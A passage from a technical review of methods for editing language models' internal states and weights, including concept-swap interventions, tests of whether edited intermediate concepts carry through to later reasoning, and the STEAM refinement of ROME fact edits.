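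Block 15 was a planned secondary comparison, and the study's main test of this edit, at block 31, failed. Even at block 15, the model chose the right service in only 18 of 64 cases, compared with 33 when the text contained the changed permissions. Besides being at a different depth from the late vector, the earlier edit covered 51 or 61 tokens and copied states from a run in which the fact was different, whereas Sun and Kazakov had trained the late vector to produce identifiers.

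### Replacing the concept in the middle

A more direct edit for the spouse question would replace Sunak with Starmer in the internal state between the two steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to swap concepts like this, developed mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method takes the matrix J, which approximates the effect of a small write on the last layer, and averages it over 1,000 prompts and over the effects on the current and later positions. Combining this average with the unembedding gives a direction for each token at each layer. Adding that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the token at some point. If V has the directions for the old and new concepts as its columns, the swap is

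c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and σ exchanges the two numbers in c. If the state h contains 4 units of "Sunak" and 1 of "Starmer", the edited state contains 1 and 4. The part of h perpendicular to both directions doesn't change.

In the main test of what the model reports, it had to think of an item in a category and then name it. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every token position made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps put the new item among the five most likely outputs in 88% of trials, although it had started outside the top ten. Gurnee and colleagues also recorded broader vectors for each concept and split each vector into a part they could build from 16 token directions and a remainder. The first part made up only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, succeeded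 in 5%.

Naming the new item tests only efficacy, because the model doesn't have to infer anything from "Rugby". Another experiment comes closer to showing that later computation can use a concept when needed. Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" throughout a message in which the user asked the model to report any implanted thought. The model did not output the word until the point in its reply where it described the thought. They also report that suppressing these representations leaves the model fluent but impairs more complex reasoning. This is evidence that reasoning depends on the representations, but removing a concept doesn't test whether the model would infer the new consequence if the concept were replaced.

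Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe a test of whether editing an unstated intermediate concept changes a model's answer to match. For example, an edit from Brazil to Mexico counts as successful only if the answer becomes "Spanish". They cite their earlier work on the transformer Qwen3.6-27B, in which 47 of 90 edits succeeded. With a different version of the edit, 5 of 90 succeeded in the much smaller Pythia-2.8B, which had answered only 19 of the original questions correctly.

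The work mainly concerns Mamba, a family of non-transformer models that carry information forward in a recurrent state. A modified edit put the new concept among Mamba-2's top five outputs in 333 of 335 naming trials. On two-step questions, however, such edits often made the models output the concept itself, such as "Mexico" when the question asked for a language.

### A shortcut through the middle layers

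Weight edits may cause a similar problem in transformers. In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared facts edited with ROME, such as the Eiffel Tower being in London, with facts about London that the model had learned in training, such as the Thames flowing through it. They used the logit lens to follow the probability of "London" from layer to layer. It rose gradually for the learned facts, but for edited facts it jumped in the middle layers and soon levelled off. They interpret this as a shortcut to the target token that bypasses the model's normal reasoning.

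The measurement is compatible with that interpretation but doesn't establish it. ROME's search rewards the target token, so an early rise in that token's probability is unsurprising. The logit lens also can't show whether later layers use the same state to infer that the tower is in England.

STEAM adds a term to ROME's search that pulls the state at layers 13 to 17 towards the model's average state for known facts with the same object. If the shortcut hinders reasoning, this should improve portability, which is accuracy on questions that require reasoning from the edit. Portability improved in all three models tested. With ROME, it rose from 32.4% to 37.0% in GPT-J, from 45.4% to 47.4% in Qwen2-7B and from 42.8% to 45.9% in Llama-3-8B. The largest gain was 5.7 points, in Llama with a corrected version of ROME. Efficacy and generality hardly changed.

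The model still failed more than half of the reasoning questions. This may be partly because the average states come from positions where the model is about to output "London", so they may contain little else about the city. Jeong and colleagues tested only weight edits, but an equivalent edit at run time should create the same shortcut.
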